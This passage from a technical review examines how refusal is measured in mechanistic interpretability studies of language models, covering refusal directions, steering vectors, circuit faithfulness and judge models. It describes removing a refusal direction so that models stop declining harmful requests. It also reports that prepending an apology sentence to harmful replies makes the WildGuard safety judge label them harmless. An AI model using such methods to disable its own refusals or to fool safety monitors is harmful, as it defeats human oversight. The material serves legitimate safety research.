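Phrase matching did better in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), where it agreed with human annotators on 90 per cent of replies. WildGuard, a widely used judge model, agreed on 96 per cent. But both figures exclude replies on which the annotators disagreed with each other, including some partly compliant replies that WildGuard labelled as refusals.

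Judge models seem to err mostly by labelling compliance as refusal. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), seven of the eight disagreements with a human reader were of this kind. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports five disagreements in 50 replies, again all of this kind. The three human annotators had split two to one on each of those five, so the replies were borderline and calling the labels errors is a little harsh.

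The mistakes in *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of questions about culture, are harder to excuse. Annotators reviewed 500 replies that a small general-purpose model had labelled as refusals and found a substantive answer in 136 of them. They did not review replies labelled as compliance, so the check could not have found missed refusals. In *DDOR* (2026), an even smaller judge made only six errors in 400 replies, again all replies wrongly labelled as refusals. That judge was a guard model, trained specifically to label unsafe content and refusals. How well a judge works evidently depends on its training and on the replies it labels, so a good result on one dataset is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

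### Arditi and colleagues' two scores

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for much of the later research in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each, they looked for one direction that would stop the model refusing harmful requests when removed and make it refuse harmless ones when added.

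To test necessity, they gave each model 100 harmful requests and let it write up to 512 tokens under greedy decoding. Each reply got two scores. The refusal score was 1 if any of 12 phrases appeared anywhere in the reply. The safety score was 1 if Llama Guard 2, a judge model from Meta, labelled the reply safe.

The two scores usually moved together, but in Llama-3 8B, removing the direction cut the refusal score from 95 to 1 per cent and the safety score only from 97 to 15 per cent. At least 14 per cent of the replies therefore contained neither a refusal phrase nor anything the judge classified as harmful.

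Arditi and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, explained that it is round. Another model answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a mixture of baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, which are roughly the ingredients of a bath bomb. This second model was incompetent and no longer refusing, but it got the same safety score as a refusal. In the opposite case, a model began with "As an AI language model, I cannot" and then outlined what the user wanted.

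The safety score is the better measure of whether an intervention makes a model dangerous. But a claim about the mechanism of refusal is about whether the model declines, and a harmless reply is not evidence that it declined.

### Choosing a direction from the first token

Arditi and colleagues used full replies only for the final test. They had a candidate direction for every layer and every token position between the end of the request and the start of the reply, and writing out replies for all of them would have been slow. They therefore compared the candidates by refusal log-odds, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. They chose the candidate whose removal gave the lowest average log-odds on the harmful prompts, subject to three conditions:

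- Adding the direction had to raise the average log-odds on harmless prompts above zero.
- Removing it had to change the first-token probabilities on harmless prompts by less than 0.1 nats of KL divergence, on average.
- It could not come from the last 20 per cent of the layers.

| Model | Log-odds on harmful prompts, direction removed | Log-odds on harmless prompts, direction added | KL on harmless prompts |
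|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | −9.7 | 7.7 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3 70B | −7.8 | 0.1 | 0.021 |
| Qwen 7B | −5.4 | 1.1 | 0.069 |
| Gemma 7B | −12.2 | 6.9 | 0.091 |

The condition for sufficiency is lenient, since a direction with log-odds of 7.7 and one with log-odds of 0.1 both passed. These values correspond to probabilities of more than 99.9 per cent and about 53 per cent, respectively, that the reply starts with a refusal opener.

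The prompts also made the task easier, because Arditi and colleagues had used the same log-odds to discard harmful prompts that scored below zero and harmless prompts that scored above it. This filter probably removed harmful requests that the model refused in unusual words, so the selected direction is the best one for refusals that begin in the usual way.

### KL divergence as a check for side effects

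In circuit studies, a low KL on prompts that elicit the behaviour means that the circuit behaves like the full model. Arditi and colleagues wanted the model's response to harmful prompts to change, so they calculated KL on harmless prompts, where a low value means that removing the direction barely changed ordinary replies. A low value is not evidence that the direction is involved in refusal, because removing a direction that the model never uses would give a KL of zero.

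Such a check is necessary because damaging a model can also stop it from refusing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, removed several candidate directions from Llama-3.1 8B. Removing the one they had selected lowered the refusal rate from 99 to 2 per cent and hardly affected the model's score on ARC-C, a test of science questions. Removing a candidate from an early layer lowered the refusal rate to 55 per cent, but the ARC-C score fell from 52 to 33. Someone who measured only refusal might have taken this second direction for part of the mechanism.

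KL on the first token is a rough check. Removing Qwen 7B's refusal direction lowered its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 48.1 to 41.8 per cent, although its KL was well within the limit. Gemma 7B had a higher KL but lost less than one point. The choice of threshold is also subjective, and Wang and colleagues set theirs at 0.2.

All 13 models did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues point out that the test includes conspiracy theories and stereotypes, subjects on which a model with safeguards may answer differently from one without. The drop could therefore be a side effect or part of what the direction normally does.

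### Why the last layers do not count

In the model's last layers, activations are close to becoming token scores, and some directions correspond almost directly to words such as "I" or "As". Removing one of these directions would stop the model from using its normal refusal opener. The log-odds would drop sharply and the direction would look like an excellent candidate, even if the model still refused in other words. The direction would explain how the model starts the sentence but not its decision to refuse. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers for this reason.

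Arditi and colleagues also asked Llama-3 8B, with its direction removed, to repeat a standard refusal sentence, and it did. This is good evidence that the intervention had not merely blocked the words, though it comes from one sentence and one model. The test does not show what the direction represents, and they accept that it could be something like "harm" or "danger".

The 80 per cent cut-off is a rule of thumb. In Qwen 72B, the chosen direction came from layer 62 of 80, just inside the limit. A more direct check is to pass the direction through the model's output layer and see which tokens it promotes. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) did this for a direction that separated made-up answers from admissions of ignorance in Qwen3-1.7B. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", a common start to that model's refusals. The paper concludes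 that the direction reflects a late choice of opening word more than general self-knowledge.

Methods that select directions without using output tokens still need these filters. Siu and colleagues select directions by how similar each one makes the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, but they also exclude the last fifth of the layers and candidates with a high KL divergence.

### Partial refusals

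A yes-or-no label forces a half-refusal into one category or the other. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, use a graded score instead. They sample five openings of 15 tokens for each prompt and compare them with three lists of phrases:

| What the opening contains | Value |
|---|---|
| Full refusal, such as "I cannot" | 1 |
| Partial refusal, such as "I'm just an AI" | 0.5 |
| Both refusal and compliance phrases | 0 |
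| No phrase from any list | −0.5 |
| Full compliance, such as "Sure" | −1 |

They multiply each value by the probability of that opening and add up the results:

refusal(x) = Σ p(s | x) × f(s)

Here *x* is the prompt, *s* is an opening and f(s) is its value. Suppose a model has a 40 per cent chance of opening with "I cannot", 20 per cent with "I'm just an AI" and 10 per cent with "Sure". These contribute 0.4, 0.1 and −0.1, for a score of 0.4. As written, the formula does not divide by the total probability of the sampled openings. A model that always refuses, but spreads its probability over hundreds of different openings, would therefore score close to zero, much like a model that is equally likely to refuse or comply.

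The graded score correctly counts "I'm happy to help" as compliance, whereas a score based on "I" would not. But it still depends on lists of expected words, so it counts a response that opens with other words as half compliant. Cyberey and Evans also found a kind of censorship that no such list would catch. When they asked models derived from DeepSeek-R1 about politically sensitive subjects in China, the models often skipped their usual reasoning and recited an official position. 95 per cent of the prompts about Taiwan's sovereignty produced this behaviour without a direct refusal.

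A judge can also produce a graded score. Cyberey and Evans evaluated their interventions with the probability that WildGuard assigned to "yes" when deciding whether a reply was a refusal. This probability measures the judge's confidence that the reply is a refusal, not how much the model withheld, so a partial answer can still score close to 1.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) labels refusals in several layers, including the reason the model gives, instead of using a single scale. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) addresses prompts that a model refuses on some attempts and answers on others. It samples 25 replies per prompt and keeps a prompt only if at least 80 per cent of the replies are refusals or at least 80 per cent are answers. This gives cleaner groups for finding a direction, but it excludes the prompts with mixed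 results, which might tell us most about what determines whether the model refuses.

### Other languages and other actions

First-token scores need a separate set of opening tokens for each language. Wang and colleagues studied 14 languages and chose the tokens that often began replies to harmful prompts but not to harmless ones. For Qwen2.5 7B these included "I" and "As" in English, "Ich" and "Es" in German, and "Я" in Russian. Like "I", "Ich" can also begin a helpful reply, such as "Ich kann dir helfen" ("I can help you").

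For the final test, Wang and colleagues translated replies into English and gave them to WildGuard. This let the English judge label replies in every language, but a mistranslation could change the label. Translation quality also varied between languages, so differences in measured refusal may be partly due to translation.

When a model can use tools, even an accurate label for its text is not enough to establish whether it refused, because it may decline in words and still carry out the action. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) therefore scores what models write separately from the safety of their tool calls.

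### Judges that rely on refusal phrases

Arditi and colleagues added a safety judge because phrase matching ignores the content of a reply. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that the same phrases can mislead safety judges. They inserted a refusal sentence, such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request," at the beginning of harmful replies from a standard test set and left the harmful content unchanged. At least one of three such sentences changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to unharmful on 37.7 per cent of the replies. Three control sentences, one of them about the capital of France, did so on only 0.7 per cent. WildGuard had originally detected just 67 per cent of the harmful replies, so the refusal sentences reversed more than half of its detections.

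The likely cause is WildGuard's training data, which contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled "unharmful". Two judges trained on data with more varied safe replies changed their verdicts only about 5 per cent of the time, close to their rates for the control sentences. Feng and colleagues did not test Llama Guard 2, the judge in Arditi and colleagues' study, but two versions of its successor changed their verdicts on 6 and 18 per cent of the replies.

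The inserted sentences also affected refusal labels. For 52 per cent of the harmful replies, at least one of the three sentences changed WildGuard's label from "compliance" to "refusal". Phrase matching would have made the same mistake every time. A phrase-based score and a judge may therefore agree because both are responding to an apology at the start of the reply. The problem with late layers applies here too, because an intervention that only suppressed apologies could lower the refusal score and also make the judge more likely to detect harmful content that the reply would have contained anyway.

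### How wrong labels distort an explanation

If a method makes the same errors before and after an intervention, it usually makes the effect look smaller. When the true refusal rate is *p*, the measured rate is:

measured rate = p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate

In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, phrase matching detected 56 per cent of refusals (its recall) and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of non-refusals (its false positive rate). At those rates, a true fall in refusal from 90 to 10 per cent would appear as a fall from 51 to 9 per cent. Because the measured effect is about half its real size, a researcher might reject a component that matters.

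Errors that change with the intervention are more serious because they can make an effect appear where there is none. Suppose a model refuses 90 per cent of requests before and after an intervention that makes it decline indirectly instead of saying "I cannot". If recall drops from 95 to 56 per cent, the measured refusal rate falls from about 86 to 51 per cent. The researcher would report that a component is necessary for refusal when it only affects how the model phrases refusals. *Behavior Beyond Text* screens for broken text so that gibberish does not count as compliance, and does not interpret refusal rates when a quarter or more of the replies are broken.

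False positives mainly undermine claims of sufficiency. If adding a direction makes a model answer with warnings and disclaimers, a judge that over-reports refusal will count those answers as refusals, and the direction will appear to cause refusal. With first-token scores, a component that makes the model speak in the first person could also appear to cause refusal. Checking the judge only on the original model's replies does little to prevent these errors, because the intervention may produce the kind of reply that the judge mislabels.

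## Scoring a whole response instead of its first token

Researchers searching for a circuit have to score thousands of small changes to a model. That is too many to generate a full reply for each, so many researchers score only the first token, as Arditi and colleagues did when choosing a direction. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha developed a way to score a whole response without regenerating it for each change. They studied steering, in which researchers add a vector, such as a refusal direction, to a model's activations or subtract it from them while the model runs. They wanted to know which edges carry the vector's effect to the output.

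### From one position to many

Their procedure extends activation patching to long answers:

1. The model answers each prompt twice, with and without steering. Cheng and colleagues keep the pair only if steering turned a refusal into an answer or an answer into a refusal.
2. They take one of the two responses as fixed text and feed it to the model, which is called teacher forcing.
3. At every position, they check which token the steered and unsteered runs would each write next, given the same fixed text so far. They ignore positions where the runs agree.
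4. At the other positions, they take the logit of the steered run's token minus the logit of the unsteered run's token.
5. They average these logit differences.

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes teacher forcing as joining a prompt to a fixed answer and predicting all the answer's tokens in a single pass. The model's prediction at one position doesn't affect its input at the next, so if it would have written "I" where the fixed answer has "Sure", it still receives "Sure". Using the same text for both runs also lets us compare them position by position, which would mean little if one run produced a refusal and the other a recipe.

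To test a circuit, Cheng and colleagues keep the steered signals on its edges and use unsteered signals everywhere else. The score then goes into the normalised faithfulness ratio, with the steered run in place of the full model and the unsteered run in place of the empty circuit. In this invented example, the fixed response begins "Sure, here":

| Fixed text so far | Steered run prefers | Unsteered run prefers | Logit difference, steered | Logit difference, unsteered | Logit difference, circuit |
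|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | "Sure" | "I" | 1.0 | −5.0 | −0.2 |
| "Sure" | "," | "," | not scored | not scored | not scored |
| "Sure," | "here" | "but" | 3.0 | −3.0 | 2.4 |
| Average | | | 2.0 | −4.0 | 1.1 |

The circuit's faithfulness is (1.1 + 4.0) / (2.0 + 4.0), or 0.85, which is just enough to pass the usual threshold.

The real circuits found by Cheng and colleagues reached 85 per cent with fairly few edges, about 8 to 11 per cent of the total. They needed 900 of 8,790 edges in Gemma 2 2B, 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama 3.2 3B and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen 3 8B. These totals cover only the part of the model after the point of steering, because steering cannot affect anything earlier, so the search excludes whatever first produces the refusal signal.

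Random circuits of twice the size scored below 10 per cent, so the choice of edges matters. The complement, meaning all the edges outside the circuit, scored near zero, but this may not be strong evidence that the circuit is necessary. *Query Circuits* (2025) tested several search methods on multiple-choice questions and found that the circuits differed in quality, yet their complements all scored about equally badly. Removing a few essential edges can ruin a complement, even if the circuit that contains them is poor.

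Cheng and colleagues also compared three refusal vectors, one calculated from average activations and two found by training. A circuit found with one vector kept most of its faithfulness when they used it with another. This suggests that the vectors act through much the same pathways, at least by this score.

Long answers can dominate an average over positions. In Llama 3.2 3B, refusals of 83 harmful prompts supplied 592 positions, while the steered answers to the same prompts supplied 7,029. If every position counts equally, the score mostly measures how the circuit continues an answer, and much less how it refuses. Cheng and colleagues also searched for circuits using each type of response separately. Those circuits were mostly faithful too, and no type was consistently best.

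### Directional KL divergence

Because steering changes the probabilities of more than two tokens, Cheng and colleagues also tried a second measure, which they call directional KL divergence. If S is the steered run's distribution over the next token, U is the unsteered run's and Q is the patched run's, then:

directional KL = KL(U‖Q) − KL(S‖Q)

The first term rises as the patched run moves away from the unsteered run. The second falls as it approaches the steered run, which raises the total. Plain KL from the unsteered run is the first term alone, so it credits any departure from U, including one that leads away from S as well. Another invented example shows the difference:

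| | "I" | "Sure" | "Paris" | Plain KL from unsteered run | Directional KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered run | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | −2.46 |
| Steered run | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| Patch A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 2.46 | 0 |
| Patch B | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.905 | 4.50 | 2.46 |

Patch A makes the model write "Paris", which neither run would do. Plain KL gives the patch the same score as full steering. Directional KL does better, placing it halfway between the two runs, but that still counts as 50 per cent faithfulness on the normalised scale, even though the circuit's output is nonsense.

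Patch B is worse. It also makes the model write "Paris", yet its directional KL is exactly that of full steering. The reason becomes clear when the formula is rearranged:

directional KL = constant + Σ (S(t) − U(t)) × logit(t)

Here logit(t) is the patched run's score for token *t*, and the constant does not depend on the patch. Directional KL is a weighted sum of logits, with each token weighted by the change in its probability under steering. In the example, "Sure" has a weight of 0.85, "I" has −0.85 and "Paris" has zero. When steering moves probability between only two tokens, directional KL and logit difference are essentially the same measure, and neither is affected by a change in a third token's logit.

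This probably explains why the two measures gave nearly equal results in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Cheng and colleagues tried directional KL with three thresholds, each time ignoring positions where the KL between the steered and unsteered runs was below the threshold. In Gemma 2 2B, the number of positions varied enormously:

| Measure | Positions scored |
|---|---|
| Logit difference | 40,473 |
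| Directional KL, threshold 0 | 153,896 |
| Directional KL, threshold 1 | 31,100 |
| Directional KL, threshold 5 | 2,423 |

Average faithfulness was marginally higher with a threshold of 1 and marginally lower with a threshold of 5. Cheng and colleagues kept logit difference as their main measure because it is better established. The agreement shows that their result does not depend on which positions they included, but the two measures are too closely related for either to provide much confirmation of the other.

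### Where teacher forcing is too lenient

The circuit in the first example passes with 85 per cent, but it would probably refuse if it generated its own reply. It scores "I" 0.2 higher than "Sure" at the first position, so under greedy decoding its reply would begin with "I". Teacher forcing hides this because it supplies "Sure" as context for the next prediction, whatever the circuit predicted. An early error therefore lowers the circuit's score slightly at one position and doesn't affect later predictions.

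The score also doesn't measure a circuit's effect where the steered and unsteered runs agree. Logit difference used only about a quarter of the positions in Gemma 2 2B. Directional KL with a threshold of zero includes the rest, but if S and U are identical at a position, the formula gives zero for every Q. A circuit could therefore corrupt the punctuation and ordinary words that both runs share without lowering its faithfulness score.

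Some failures, such as not stopping, occur only when a model generates its own response, because a fixed response already has an end. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), Llama 3.1 steered away from refusal failed to finish its reply to 7 of 24 prompts within 4,096 tokens. Yang, Meier and colleagues found in *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) that when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the measured effect of an intervention also depends on whether researchers keep that reasoning fixed, remove it or let the model rewrite it.

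Filtering the pairs narrows the claim further, because the circuits describe only cases where steering succeeded. Steering failed on 15 to 20 per cent of harmful test prompts, depending on the model. The circuits can't explain why models still refuse some prompts despite steering, which is arguably the more interesting question for safety.

Cheng and colleagues scored their circuits only with teacher forcing and never had a circuit generate text on its own. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) did this with a different model, Qwen2.5-7B. They used the same position-by-position score, searched for a circuit using 64 prompts on which steering had worked, and then let the model write replies to 64 other prompts. The circuit contained 4 per cent of the candidate edges and had a faithfulness of 87 per cent.

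| Condition | Replies that WildGuard labelled refusals |
|---|---|
| No steering | 98.4% |
| Full steering | 3.1% |
| Steering through the circuit only | 9.4% |
| Steering through a random circuit of the same size | 98.4% |
| Full steering with the circuit removed | 98.4% |

The circuit preserved 93 per cent of the effect on refusal, slightly more than its faithfulness score would suggest. This is the best evidence so far that circuits found with teacher-forced scores can also work in free text. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also calculate confidence intervals using the number of prompts, not positions, as the sample size. This is the right choice because tokens in the same reply are not independent, and Cheng and colleagues' 40,473 positions came from only about 180 prompts.

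In another, less encouraging experiment, they built two circuits of 10,699 edges each and scored both by refusal log-odds at the end of the prompt. One reached 86 per cent faithfulness and the other 71 per cent. In generated text, the first preserved 88 per cent of the difference in refusal between the intact model and one with the refusal direction removed, but the second preserved only 30 per cent. A 15-point gap in the first-token score corresponded to a 58-point gap in behaviour. They gave neither circuit a whole-response score, so it is unclear whether such a score would have predicted the difference better.

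### Letting the model write

Cheng and colleagues did generate text in other experiments. One tested which part of the attention mechanism steering works through. An attention head calculates a pattern, which sets how much it reads from each earlier position, and values, which are the information it reads there. To freeze the patterns, they ran the model without steering, stored the patterns, and used them in a steered run to choose the next token. They repeated this for every token of the reply, so any error could affect the rest of the text. They froze the values in the same way.

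The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, in that order. On harmful prompts, steering should stop the model refusing, so a high rate of unsafe replies means it worked. On harmless prompts, steering should make the model refuse, so a low rate of non-refusals means it worked.

| Intervention during steering | Harmful prompts with an unsafe reply (%) | Harmless prompts not refused (%) | Average loss (percentage points) |
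|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80, 85, 83 | 0, 3, 2 | 0 |
| Attention patterns frozen | 74, 70, 70 | 3, 14, 7 | 8.83 |
| Attention values frozen | 6, 25, 33 | 57, 99, 49 | 64 |
| Vector's direct effect on MLPs removed | 57, 9, 50 | 29, 53, 62 | 45 |

The average loss was 8.83 points from freezing the patterns and 64 from freezing the values. Steering therefore seems to change mainly what attention heads copy, and much less which tokens they attend to. The loss from freezing the patterns varied, and was 15 points for Llama 3.2 3B on harmful prompts. The MLP blocks also matter, but the loss in the last row is not directly comparable to the loss from freezing the values. The last row removes only the vector's direct effect on the MLP blocks, whereas freezing the values also blocks changes that steering made in earlier layers.

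The number of edges a component has in a circuit is a poor measure of its importance. About 44 per cent of the edges in Llama 3.2 3B's circuit lead into the calculation of attention patterns, but only 7.5 per cent of the 1,000 highest-ranked edges do. Both the ranking by token scores and the generated text indicate that attention patterns are secondary.

In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested how many of the refusal vector's entries are needed for steering. They zeroed the entries with the smallest estimated effect relative to their size, then generated responses with the steered model. In Llama 3.2 3B, the vector computed from average activations has 3,072 entries.

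| Entries set to zero | Harmful prompts with an unsafe reply | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 3% |
| 96.2% | 83% | 3.5% |
| 99.3% | 74% | 88.5% |
| 99.7% | 76% | 95.5% |

With 96 per cent of its entries removed, the vector still suppressed and induced refusal almost perfectly. With 99.3 per cent removed, which left only about 20 entries, it still suppressed refusal on 74 per cent of the harmful prompts. But it largely failed to induce refusal, and the model did not refuse 88.5 per cent of the harmless prompts.

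Anyone who tested only harmful prompts would conclude that a few entries carry the refusal signal. Cheng and colleagues highlight that success on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful prompts, dropped by only about 5 points with 99.7 per cent of the entries removed. Averaging the two tests would also mislead, because one effect mostly survived and the other nearly disappeared. The average success rate fell from 91 per cent with no entries removed to about 43 per cent with 99.3 per cent removed, which looks like the loss of half the mechanism.

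It is not clear why the two effects differ. Making a model refuse a recipe request may take stronger steering than making it answer a request it would normally decline. General damage to the model may also contribute. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was 12.0 without steering, 15.8 with the full vector and 19.4 with 99.3 per cent of the entries removed. The smaller vector therefore disrupted text prediction more than the full one, and some of the remaining suppression could come from disruption that has little to do with refusal.

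Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, show a practical way to combine internal and behavioural scores in a search. They looked for the smallest set of attention and MLP components from which removing the refusal direction would have the same effect as removing it from the residual stream. They first discarded components using an activation measure, the average projection on the refusal direction. This measure takes little compute and changes smoothly, and incoherent text cannot inflate it. They then pruned the remaining components by generating replies and counting how many Llama Guard 3 classified as harmful.

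In four models, the final sets contained 28 to 48 per cent of the components and preserved 88 to 101 per cent of the effect on new prompts. Siu and colleagues tested the components outside each set on generated text too. These preserved only 1.6 and 3.3 per cent of the effect in two models, but 17.8 per cent in Mistral Small 3.2 and 34.6 per cent in Qwen3-4B, where they can evidently produce part of the effect themselves. But all of these tests measured whether the models stopped refusing harmful requests. After the result for Llama 3.2 3B, it would be unwise to assume that the same components can also cause refusal.

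### Generative causal mediation

The circuit that carries a steering vector's effect to the output may differ from the one that produces the behaviour without steering. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found a large difference between the two for sycophancy. A circuit of 2,998 edges carried nearly all of a vector's effect. On a 100-point scale, full steering lowered the sycophancy of generated replies from 80.2 to 38.7, and steering through the circuit alone lowered it to 39.4. But when they made the model sycophantic with ordinary instructions, even a circuit of 99,979 edges reached only 77 per cent faithfulness.

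Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, also start from ordinary prompts. For each behaviour, they write 50 pairs of prompts that differ in a small detail and produce contrasting responses. In the refusal pairs, one prompt is harmless and the other harmful. In the sycophancy pairs, the user asks for feedback on a poem and says they either love it or hate it. The model's responses to both prompts become the fixed texts.

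Sankaranarayanan and colleagues then run the model on the original prompt and patch one attention head at a time with its activation from the contrasting prompt. They score the head by:

effect = log p(contrasting response) − log p(original response)

Both probabilities are conditional on the original prompt with the patch in place. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, with each token predicted from the fixed tokens before it, so this is teacher forcing again. A head scores high if it makes the whole refusal more likely relative to the whole helpful answer, and this scoring doesn't require anyone to choose a list of refusal openers.

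The formula sums over tokens, so a response's length affects the score. Suppose one head slightly disrupts a helpful answer of 200 tokens, lowering each token's log-probability by 0.05. Another raises the log-probability of the first word of a 20-token refusal by 5. The first head scores 10 and the second scores 5, although the second looks much more like part of a refusal mechanism. Averaging per token would reverse the order, with scores of 0.05 and 0.25. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu average per token in their version of this measure for sycophancy.

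To test the ranking, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered the top-scoring heads and had the model generate full replies. A reply counted as a success only if a judge model gave it full marks for the target behaviour, fluency and relevance, which excluded gibberish. They compared the top-scoring heads with heads chosen by probes and heads chosen at random. The table shows the success rates for one steering method, averaged over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads.

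| Task | Model | Patching | Probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causing refusal | Qwen-14B | 46% | 20% | 25% |
| Causing refusal | OLMo-13B | 55% | 58% | 28% |
| Causing refusal | SOLAR-10.7B | 24% | 14% | 13% |
| Reducing sycophancy | Qwen-14B | 78% | 66% | 64% |
| Reducing sycophancy | OLMo-13B | 70% | 64% | 53% |
| Reducing sycophancy | SOLAR-10.7B | 79% | 71% | 60% |

Patching beat random selection in every case and probes in all but one. A faster, gradient-based approximation did as well as patching on average. The whole-response score therefore finds heads that influence free text.

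These heads may not be the mechanism. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered 5 per cent of Qwen-14B's heads to cause refusal, the best success rate was 90 per cent with heads chosen by patching and 68 per cent with random heads. But with 10 per cent of the heads, a random selection reached 94 per cent. For sycophancy, steering a random 3 per cent of the heads was enough to reach 100 per cent. If almost any small group of heads can produce the effect at the right strength, successful steering is very weak evidence of which heads the model normally uses.

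The judge's questions also limit what the success rates mean. For refusal, the judge decided whether one reply expressed more hesitation than another, but a hesitant reply can still comply. For sycophancy, it decided whether a reply offered more suggestions or pointed out more flaws, so a model that invented faults in a good poem would score well. Since the prompts differed only in the user's opinion, the heads may carry only the information that the user dislikes the poem.

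The results on new datasets fit this suspicion. Refusal steering succeeded on 40 to 80 per cent of ordinary harmless requests, depending on the model. Sycophancy steering succeeded on only 10 to 30 per cent of prompts in which a supposed expert stated an opinion about language research. Agreeing with an expert and praising a user's poem are both called sycophancy, but heads that control one apparently have much less control over the other.

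## Refusal mechanisms that pass one criterion and fail another

A model can recognise a sensitive subject and then refuse, dodge the question, recite propaganda or simply answer. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the attention heads that turn this recognition into a refusal. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads, and 120 questions about subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Frank paired each question with one about another country, for example asking the same thing about Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the Berlin Wall.

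Frank ranked the heads in several ways, and the top head depended on the ranking. The head that looks most like the start of the mechanism, L17.H17 (head 17 in layer 17), scores very low on one of the most common measures.

### Carriers and a trigger

Direct logit attribution measures how much a head's own output raises the logits of refusal tokens. Each head adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can calculate this contribution by multiplying the output by the model's final matrix. For both a sensitive question and its matching question, Frank took the head's average contribution to a set of refusal tokens and subtracted its contribution to the first word of the model's answer to the matching question. The head's score is the difference on the sensitive question minus the difference on the matching one.

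Direct attribution ranked L17.H17 149th on the first 24 pairs of questions and 292nd on all 120. The top-ranked head on the first 24 was in the last layer. Late heads have an advantage under this method because their output goes almost straight to the logits. The method doesn't measure the effect a head in layer 17 can have by changing what later heads do.

Swapping activations, which Frank calls interchange, does capture such indirect effects. Frank had the model answer the matching question, kept the answer as fixed text, and measured its negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token after each of the two questions. The answer is less likely after the sensitive question, and the difference is the gap:

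necessity = (NLL after sensitive question − NLL with the head's activation from the matching question) / gap

sufficiency = (NLL after matching question with the head's activation from the sensitive one − NLL after matching question) / gap

Suppose the NLL is 3.0 after the sensitive question and 1.0 after the matching one, a gap of 2.0. If a swap lowers the 3.0 to 2.98, it closes 1 per cent of that gap, so the head's necessity is 1 per cent. If the opposite swap raises the 1.0 to 1.01, the head's sufficiency is 0.5 per cent.

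The real figures for L17.H17 were 1.13 and 0.34 per cent. Both are tiny but unlikely to be noise. Frank multiplied the two effects and compared the product with 10,000 versions in which the signs were random, and none was as large.

| Measure in Qwen3-8B | Leading head | Rank of L17.H17 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attribution, 24 pairs | L35.H25 | 149th of 1,152 |
| Weakening the "sensitive subject" direction within the head | L22.H7 | 6th |
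| Swapping activations, necessity and sufficiency combined | L17.H17 | 1st of 10 tested |

When Frank removed L17.H17, five of six later heads contributed less to the refusal tokens and one contributed more. On a sample of 20 pairs, removing it weakened the later heads by 10.5 per cent on average, compared with 3.9 per cent for random heads at similar depths. Frank concludes that L17.H17 is a trigger, that heads in layers 22 and 23 amplify its signal, and that other late heads carry most of the signal to the output. On this account the rankings do not conflict, because direct attribution finds the heads that carry the signal to the output, whereas swapping activations can find a trigger that writes almost nothing to the output itself.

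I would be more cautious about calling L17.H17 a trigger for refusal.

The fixed answer in the Tiananmen example is about the Berlin Wall, so it would be unlikely after the sensitive question even in a model with no censorship. A head that only passed on the subject of the question would also score for necessity and sufficiency. L17.H17 attends mostly to the politically sensitive word, which is consistent with both explanations. Qwen also refused few of these questions. An automated check counted 9 refusals in 120 replies, and two human readers counted 22 and 44, so much of the gap must come from something other than refusal. Frank also searched narrowly, swapping activations for only ten heads.

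### What the models wrote

Frank repeated the analysis in two smaller models and found heads with larger internal effects. In Phi-4-mini, head L13.H7 had a necessity of 3.37 per cent and a sufficiency of 3.31. In Gemma-2-2B, head L13.H2 had a necessity of 8.45 per cent and a sufficiency of 1.34. Frank then intervened on single heads and groups of heads in Phi-4-mini and counted refusals in the replies.

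| Heads targeted in Phi-4-mini | Refusals, automatic labels | Refusals, human labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 | 33 of 33 |
| L13.H7 alone | 30 of 30 | 32 of 33 |
| 5 heads in layer 13 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 33 |
| 7 heads in layer 16 | not tested | 30 of 33 |
| 10 heads across layers | not tested | 8 of 33 |
| 26 heads across layers | 18 of 30 | 14 of 33 |

The human labels come from a larger experiment, in which Phi-4-mini generated 720 replies to 120 prompts under the six conditions. Annotators labelled 198 of these, 33 per condition. Frank reduced the sample to this size after the first annotator had attempted 320 replies, and chose the subset without looking at the replies or their labels. Two annotators who did not know the conditions agreed on 194 of the 198, and a third decided the other four.

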